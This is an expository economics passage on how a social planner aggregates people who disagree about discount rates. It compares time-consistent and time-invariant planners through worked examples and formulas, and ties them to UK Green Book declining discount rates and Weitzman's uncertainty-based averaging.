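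Suppose the planner always favours a transfer to someone who faces permanent destitution, whatever he did before. After the first period, she would rather Al had 2 and Bill 8 from then on than Al nothing and Bill 10. If she is consistent, she must also prefer this from the start, when the transfer changes the two lifetime values from 20 and 10 to 22 and 8. Now suppose instead that both men consume 8 in the first period. Their lifetime values are 20 and 10 if Al then has 12 and Bill 2, and 22 and 8 if Al has 14 and Bill nothing. Each man is indifferent between the two ways of reaching each value, so the planner must prefer the plan that leaves Bill with nothing. Consistency requires her to keep that preference after the first period, which contradicts her rule about destitution.

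Miyagishima keeps consistency and drops the rule that the planner must ignore the past. The planner instead converts each person's whole consumption stream, past included, into the constant level that would be equally good for that person, and then gives priority to whoever has the lowest level. Al's level is 10 and Bill's is 5, so the planner does not take from Bill to help Al. Miyagishima thinks it too harsh to leave people in severe poverty because they were imprudent, and notes that the rule can require help for a spendthrift whose prospects are bad enough. But this protection is weak for people who discount heavily. In this example, Al will consume nothing in the future and still gets no help, because his high early consumption counts for so much.

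### Oil and successive generations

Both twins are present throughout the first case, but Millner and Heal's second case spans successive generations. A country discovers a huge oil deposit and invests the revenue in public goods that benefit all citizens equally. In every generation, some citizens are Avaricious, with a high discount rate on the welfare of later generations, and others are Benevolent, with a low one. The citizens alive at each date decide how much oil to extract.

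In 2015 Millner and Heal thought most people would find time invariance ethically attractive in a social planner. Memory utility doesn't apply to a society, because the living would be no better off if their ancestors had lived better and everything else today were the same. The remaining alternative to invariance is a fixed starting date, but they found it "difficult to stomach" that a society's wellbeing should forever be counted from one special generation.

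A hypothetical example illustrates this objection. Suppose the Avaricious citizens discount at 3 per cent and the other group at 1 per cent, and the two groups have equal weights when the oil is found. After a century, the consistency rule has cut the Avaricious citizens' weight to about 12 per cent, and it continues to fall towards zero. With logarithmic utility, the planner now spends about 1.1 per cent of the country's oil wealth a year. In a neighbouring country that has the same wealth and mix of opinions but found its oil today, the planner spends 1.5 per cent. The rates differ only because the two countries found their oil at different times.

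Invariance has a drawback too, which the working paper presents as a dilemma. An invariant but inconsistent planner takes account of every living citizen's view but ignores the wishes of the dead, whose restraint left the living with oil to use. A planner who is both consistent and invariant can also respect the wishes of the dead and needs no special date, but she must adopt a single discount rate between generations and disregard everyone who favours a different one. A consistent planner whose weights shift over time avoids both problems, but only by giving a first date special status.

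By 2018 Millner and Heal had changed their position. They now offered, as an ethical standard for the oil case, a time-consistent welfare function that adds up everyone's lifetime utilities, whenever they are born. The function discounts each person's utility from her birth, using her own discount factor. A separate set of weights determines how much each person's life counts, and these don't change with the evaluation date. The planner sets the weights on ethical grounds and ignores citizens' views about how much later generations matter. Millner and Heal acknowledge that this is paternalistic if people benefit from expecting their descendants to do well.

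If time is counted from each person's birth, discounting within lives needs no national starting date, but discounting between generations still might. If every generation has equal weight, or weights fall by a constant percentage from one generation to the next, the schedule is the same from every date. Any other schedule depends on a particular starting date. The 2018 standard therefore avoids the dilemma by giving up citizens' influence over the discount rate between generations.

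In the 2018 article, Millner and Heal still use time invariance to describe politics. Living citizens, who care about the future to different degrees, bargain over extraction, while the dead and the unborn have no vote. The next generation repeats the process. If the mix of opinions stays stable, the resulting rankings are time invariant. Millner and Heal say explicitly that this implies nothing about whether invariance is ethically desirable.

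In the 2015 version, the planner combines citizens' opinions about later generations, while in the 2018 version she combines the welfare of everyone who ever lives. The later article doesn't refute the earlier argument. Someone who thinks the living have a right to decide how much weight later generations get still has a reason to favour time invariance, but must accept that each generation may overturn the last one's plan.

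### Which consistent rule?

A planner who chooses consistency still has to decide how to compare people at the start. Sprumont (2025), in *Two time-consistent Paretian solutions to the intertemporal resource allocation problem*, shows that a set of rankings, one for each possible history, is time consistent exactly when they all come from a single ranking of whole lifetime streams. Many such rankings exist, and they can disagree widely. If the twins' planner had weighted their discounted utilities equally, she would have given Ada about 33,300 and Bertha 166,700. Miyagishima's rule gives the same division in this case, because Ada gets more benefit from a given sum by spending it early. Weights proportional to the discount rates give each sister 100,000.

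Sprumont narrows the options with four conditions. The planner must respect unanimous preferences, satisfy neutrality and anonymity, and rank constant streams without regard to discount factors. These conditions require her to rescale everyone's discounted utility to a common range and apply the same symmetric rule to the results. If her rankings must also be history independent, she has to add up the rescaled utilities. This restores equal shares for the twins, who share a utility function.

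A planner who does not require history independence could instead multiply the rescaled utilities, a method named after John Nash. Sprumont derives it from the requirement that the ranking should not depend on people's utility from consumption levels that are not on offer. In a product, a further gain counts for less the more lifetime utility a person already has, including utility from the past. If Ada goes on a spree, a planner who multiplies will count her enjoyment of it against her when dividing what is left, while a planner who adds will ignore it.

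## What the choice does to discount rates for the distant future

The consistency rule shifts weight towards patient people slowly, so its largest effects are on how costs and benefits a century or more away are valued. Millner and Heal measured these effects with a model that appears in their 2015 working paper but not in the published article. In the model, a group owns one asset, such as a sovereign wealth fund or a stock of environmental quality, which grows at a constant rate of return $r$. All members have logarithmic utility and differ only in their discount rates. At each date a planner decides how much the group consumes, and the rest of the asset keeps growing.

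Logarithmic utility simplifies the problem because a person who receives a fraction $s$ of total consumption $C$ has utility $\ln(sC) = \ln s + \ln C$. The planner can therefore choose the total without considering how to divide it, and the best total is the same for a divisible good as for a public good that everyone enjoys at once. Time is continuous in the model, so discounting at rate $\delta$ multiplies utility $t$ years away by $e^{-\delta t}$.

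### The consistent planner's falling rate

Seen from the starting date, a planner with initial weights $w_i$ multiplies $\ln C$ in year $t$ by

$$B(t) = \sum_i w_i\, e^{-\delta_i t}.$$

The representative discount rate is the rate of a single imagined person who would choose the group's total consumption path. For a consistent planner, it is the rate at which $B(t)$ shrinks:

$$\tilde\delta(t) = -\frac{B'(t)}{B(t)} = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i\, w_i e^{-\delta_i t}}{\sum_i w_i e^{-\delta_i t}}.$$

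The representative rate for year $t$ is a mean of the members' rates, weighted by the consistency rule's weights for that year. The mean falls over time because impatient members lose weight fastest. Eventually the most patient member has almost all the weight, and the representative rate approaches the lowest rate in the group.

Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, had already proved this convergence without assuming logarithmic utility or a constant return. In that setting, more than one imagined person could reproduce the group's consumption path, but each one's discount rate approaches the lowest in the group. This holds however small the most patient member's initial weight is, although a small weight delays convergence.

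### The invariant planner's constant rate

On the first day, an invariant planner with the same weights ranks futures exactly as the consistent planner does. But like the invariant planner in the twins' case, she has to allow for later planners who will start again from those weights. Millner and Heal treat this as a game between her and them.

Suppose she expects her successors to spend a fraction $A$ of the asset each year. If she leaves them an amount $S$, consumption $t$ years later is $A S e^{(r-A)t}$, and its logarithm is

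$$\ln S + \ln A + (r-A)t.$$

She can influence only the first term. A member with rate $\delta_i$ values a permanent stream of $\ln S$ at $\ln S/\delta_i$, so with fixed weights $y_i$ the planner values it at $\ln S \sum_i y_i/\delta_i$. One more unit in the asset is then worth $\frac{1}{S}\sum_i y_i/\delta_i$, and one more unit of consumption today is worth $1/C$. The two are equal when

$$\frac{C}{S} = \left(\sum_i \frac{y_i}{\delta_i}\right)^{-1} = \hat\delta.$$

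The fraction $A$ drops out, so the planner spends the share $\hat\delta$ of wealth whatever she expects her successors to do, and they reason the same way. A single person with logarithmic utility spends a share of her wealth equal to her discount rate, so the group consumes like one person with the constant rate $\hat\delta$, a weighted harmonic mean of the members' rates. Games without a last date usually have other equilibria too. Millner and Heal select this one because it is the limit of the equilibria of games with a last date, as that date moves further away.

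### Three people and one asset

In Millner and Heal's example, three people have rates of 1, 1.5 and 3 per cent, and their weights are proportional to their rates. The table gives values calculated from the formulas.

| | Year 0 | Year 100 | Year 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent planner: representative rate | 2.23% | 1.55% | 1.24% |
| Consistent planner: share of the asset spent per year | 1.83% | 1.33% | 1.16% |
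| Invariant planner: representative rate and share spent | 1.83% | 1.83% | 1.83% |
| Best constant rate | 1.50% | 1.50% | 1.50% |

Both planners spend 1.83 per cent of the asset at the start. The consistent planner's discount rate in year 0 is higher than 1.83 per cent, but she plans to use a lower rate later, so she saves more than someone with a constant rate of 2.23 per cent. In year 100 she spends 1.33 per cent of what remains, while the invariant planner's successor still spends 1.83 per cent.

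The invariant planner at year 0 would also have liked the group to spend 1.33 per cent in year 100, since she ranked futures in the same way. Her successor in year 100 wants similar restraint from the planner in year 200 and doesn't get it either. If they all spent 1.5 per cent a year, each of them would judge the outcome better. For a public good, the improvement is worth as much to each planner as a 2 per cent larger asset. But spending 1.83 per cent is each planner's best choice whatever the others do, so none will keep to 1.5 per cent without some commitment.

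The best constant rate in general is

$$\delta^* = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\delta_i}{\sum_i y_i/\delta_i^2},$$

which is below $\hat\delta$ whenever the members' rates differ. Millner and Heal call a planner who follows it "second best", because a planner who could bind her successors completely would choose the falling rate instead.

Millner and Heal also consider majority voting on public goods. Each year the members vote on that year's consumption, anticipating how later votes will go, and the member with the median rate gets her preferred plan. In the example the median is 1.5 per cent, which happens to be the best constant rate. A majority always likes the voting result at least as well as the invariant planner's plan, but the planner may not. For example, if the rates were 1, 3 and 3 per cent, voting would give 3 per cent and the invariant planner's plan 2.33 per cent, while the best constant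 rate would be 1.8 per cent.

### What the experts' answers imply

Millner and Heal applied the model to a survey by Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2014), *Discounting disentangled*, which asked economists who specialise in social discounting at what rate governments should discount utility. The survey had 180 responses. Millner and Heal smoothed the answers into a continuous distribution and again set weights proportional to the rates. With those weights, the invariant planner's rate is the ordinary average of the answers and the best constant rate is their harmonic mean.

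| Way of deciding | Representative discount rate |
|---|---|
| Invariant planner | 1.15% |
| Majority vote | 0.53% |
| Second-best planner | 0.0000118% |

The last figure is so low because a harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the rates, and the reciprocal of a number near zero is very large. If nine people answer 1 per cent and a tenth person answers 0.0001 per cent, the harmonic mean is about 0.001 per cent. Many of the experts answered at or near zero, so the exact figure depends heavily on how the smoothing treats those answers. The figure shows that a few patient people can greatly lower the second-best rate, but it is a poor guide to the rate a government should use.

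Millner and Heal also report that planning falls short of the second-best level of welfare by 2.17 times as much as voting does. This comparison adds little to the discount rates themselves, because when the best rate is practically zero, the welfare lost is almost proportional to the rate used, and the ratio of the two rates, 1.15 to 0.53, is also 2.17.

The consistent planner's rate would also fall towards the lowest answer, but gradually. In the three-person example it is still 1.06 per cent after 500 years, because someone with a rate of 1.5 per cent loses influence only slowly to someone with a rate of 1 per cent.

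### Declining rates in official guidance

The UK government has used declining discount rates since 2003 in the Green Book, its guidance on assessing public projects, and many other governments have followed. The UK rates apply to inflation-adjusted money, so they account for economic growth as well as discounting utility. In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), the headline rate was 3.5 per cent, with lower rates after year 30. Later that year, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommended lower rates throughout.

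| Years from the start of the appraisal | February 2026 guidance | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |

The November 2026 Budget cut the headline rate to 3 per cent. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

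Both schedules count years from the start of each appraisal, so an official who appraises a project in 2046 starts at year 0, just as an official in 2026 did. This makes the schedules time invariant, but because their rates decline, the later official can reverse the earlier one's decision.

Suppose that in 2026 officials compare a project that pays £100 million in 2066 with one that pays £130 million in 2076. Under the recommended schedule, the rate between years 40 and 50 is 2.5 per cent. The later payment is worth £101.6 million in 2066, so they choose the later project. In 2046 the same payments are 20 and 30 years away, and the schedule's rate between those years is 3 per cent. The later payment is now worth only £96.7 million in 2066, and the officials switch to the earlier project even if they have learned nothing new about the economy or the projects.

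A schedule tied to calendar dates would avoid this. If the government applied 3 per cent up to 2056 and 2.5 per cent from then until 2101, officials in 2046 would still prefer the later payment, as they did in 2026. But officials in 2066 would choose £130 million in ten years over £100 million immediately, while officials in 2026 would have refused to wait ten years for the same increase. They would have to explain why the date alone should make a difference.

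### Disagreement and uncertainty

A declining rate can come from uncertainty instead of disagreement, and then a reversal may be justified. Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument for this in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). Suppose that one constant rate is correct but nobody knows which. The government should then average the discount factors that the possible rates imply, weighting each by its probability:

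$$\sum_k p_k\, e^{-r_k t}.$$

This has the same form as $B(t)$, with probabilities $p_k$ in place of welfare weights, so the discount rate it implies also falls towards the lowest possible rate.

In Weitzman's case, people may later learn from evidence which discount rate is correct. Suppose the candidates in 2026 are 1 and 4 per cent. The best plan is then to wait for the £130 million if the rate turns out to be 1 per cent, and to take the £100 million if it turns out to be 4 per cent. Officials who learn the answer in 2046 and act on it are carrying out the original plan, even if they appear to have changed their minds. When members of a group simply differ in patience, however, the planner knows all their rates from the start. She cannot learn later whose rate is right, because none of them is mistaken.

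In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman applied the averaging method to a survey of opinions about the right discount rate for public projects. Millner and Heal note Freeman and Groom's 2014 objection that such opinions combine ethical views about the future with forecasts of economic growth. A planner could reasonably treat the forecasts as uncertain estimates of one true number. But the planner has to assign welfare weights to the ethical views, and so has to choose between consistency and invariance.

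HM Treasury attributed the decline in the UK discount rate schedule to uncertainty about the future values of the parameters in its formula. Freeman and Groom base theirs on uncertainty about economic growth. Using data on UK consumption from 1830 to 2025, they found that ordinary fluctuations in growth are too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline, but that the possibility of a lasting slowdown justifies one of about 0.75 percentage points over a century. They deal with ethical disagreement separately, by fixing the discount rate on utility at 0.5 per cent and advising officials to show the undiscounted benefits of very long projects so that ministers can discuss fairness directly.

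This justifies revising the schedule in response to evidence, but doesn't fully justify restarting it. Starting again at year 0 in 2046 makes sense if officials are then as uncertain about the following century as they are now. If twenty more years of data have reduced that uncertainty, they should change the rates, which the five-yearly reviews would let them do. Many respondents to Freeman and Groom's own survey also expected growth to fall from 1.5 to 1 per cent over the next century. Restarting the schedule wouldn't delay a slowdown expected around 2080, so the part of the decline in discount rates that reflects slower growth should be tied to calendar dates.

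### Other ways to reconcile different rates

A government can make a consistent plan hard to amend, which protects it without changing anyone's values. Heal and Millner point out that the plan is efficient, so any later change that benefits one member harms another. If changes need unanimous consent, the plan survives even though a later planner would want to change it. The drawback is that every member gets a veto, including those whom the plan treats badly.

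Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, weaken the unanimity condition and keep a planner with one constant rate, who is both consistent and invariant. The planner must follow a preference only if everyone in every generation shares it, including people not yet born. In Jackson and Yariv's three-period example, both members wanted a change that took away $6\varepsilon$ in the second period. If new people with the same two discount factors arrive in the second period, the impatient newcomer loses $6\varepsilon$ and objects. The planner can then reject the change without violating the weaker condition.

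Feng and Ke prove that, over a long enough horizon, such a planner generally has to be more patient than the most patient individual. A simplified argument with a shared utility function shows why she can't be less patient. Suppose she gives weight $b > 0$ to a first-generation member with discount factor $\beta_L$. That member adds $b\beta_L^t$ to the planner's weight on period $t$, and nobody else's contribution is negative, so the planner's weight, $\beta^t$, must be at least $b\beta_L^t$ in every period. This eventually fails if $\beta$ is smaller than $\beta_L$. In the three-person example, her rate would have to be below 1 per cent. She discounts less than anyone in the group and may overrule a wish that every living person shares. The condition sets only an upper limit on her rate, so she needs some other reason to choose a particular rate.

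In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, Millner (2020) considers planners who disagree about the right theory of welfare but admit that they may change their minds. Each planner judges the future partly by the theories she might come to hold. Millner shows that all such planners agree on the discount rate for the distant future, even though they still disagree about the near future.

In a simplified version with two theories, one has an annual discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.95, or rates of about 1 and 5.3 per cent. Each planner sees a 10 per cent chance every year that she will switch to the other theory, and she values the following years by whichever theory she will then hold. Because both planners expect to spend time with each theory, their present theories matter less over longer periods, and their rates converge on about 2.9 per cent. If the yearly chance of switching is only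 1 per cent, the rates converge on about 1.8 per cent. The planners therefore agree only if they share an estimate of how open-minded to be, and that estimate has a large effect on the long-run rate. Their rates for the nearer future still change with the delay, so a planner who keeps her theory and applies it afresh at each date can reverse her plans.

In *Choosing the Future* (2023), a review of research on social discounting, Millner and Heal argue that neither market interest rates nor ethical argument is likely to settle the dispute over the right rate. They propose accepting that some ethical disagreement will last and using explicit methods to combine the competing views. This approach gives up on finding one correct rate and moves part of the dispute to the choice of method. For example, an invariant planner and a majority vote give rates that differ by a factor of two when applied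 to the same 180 expert answers.
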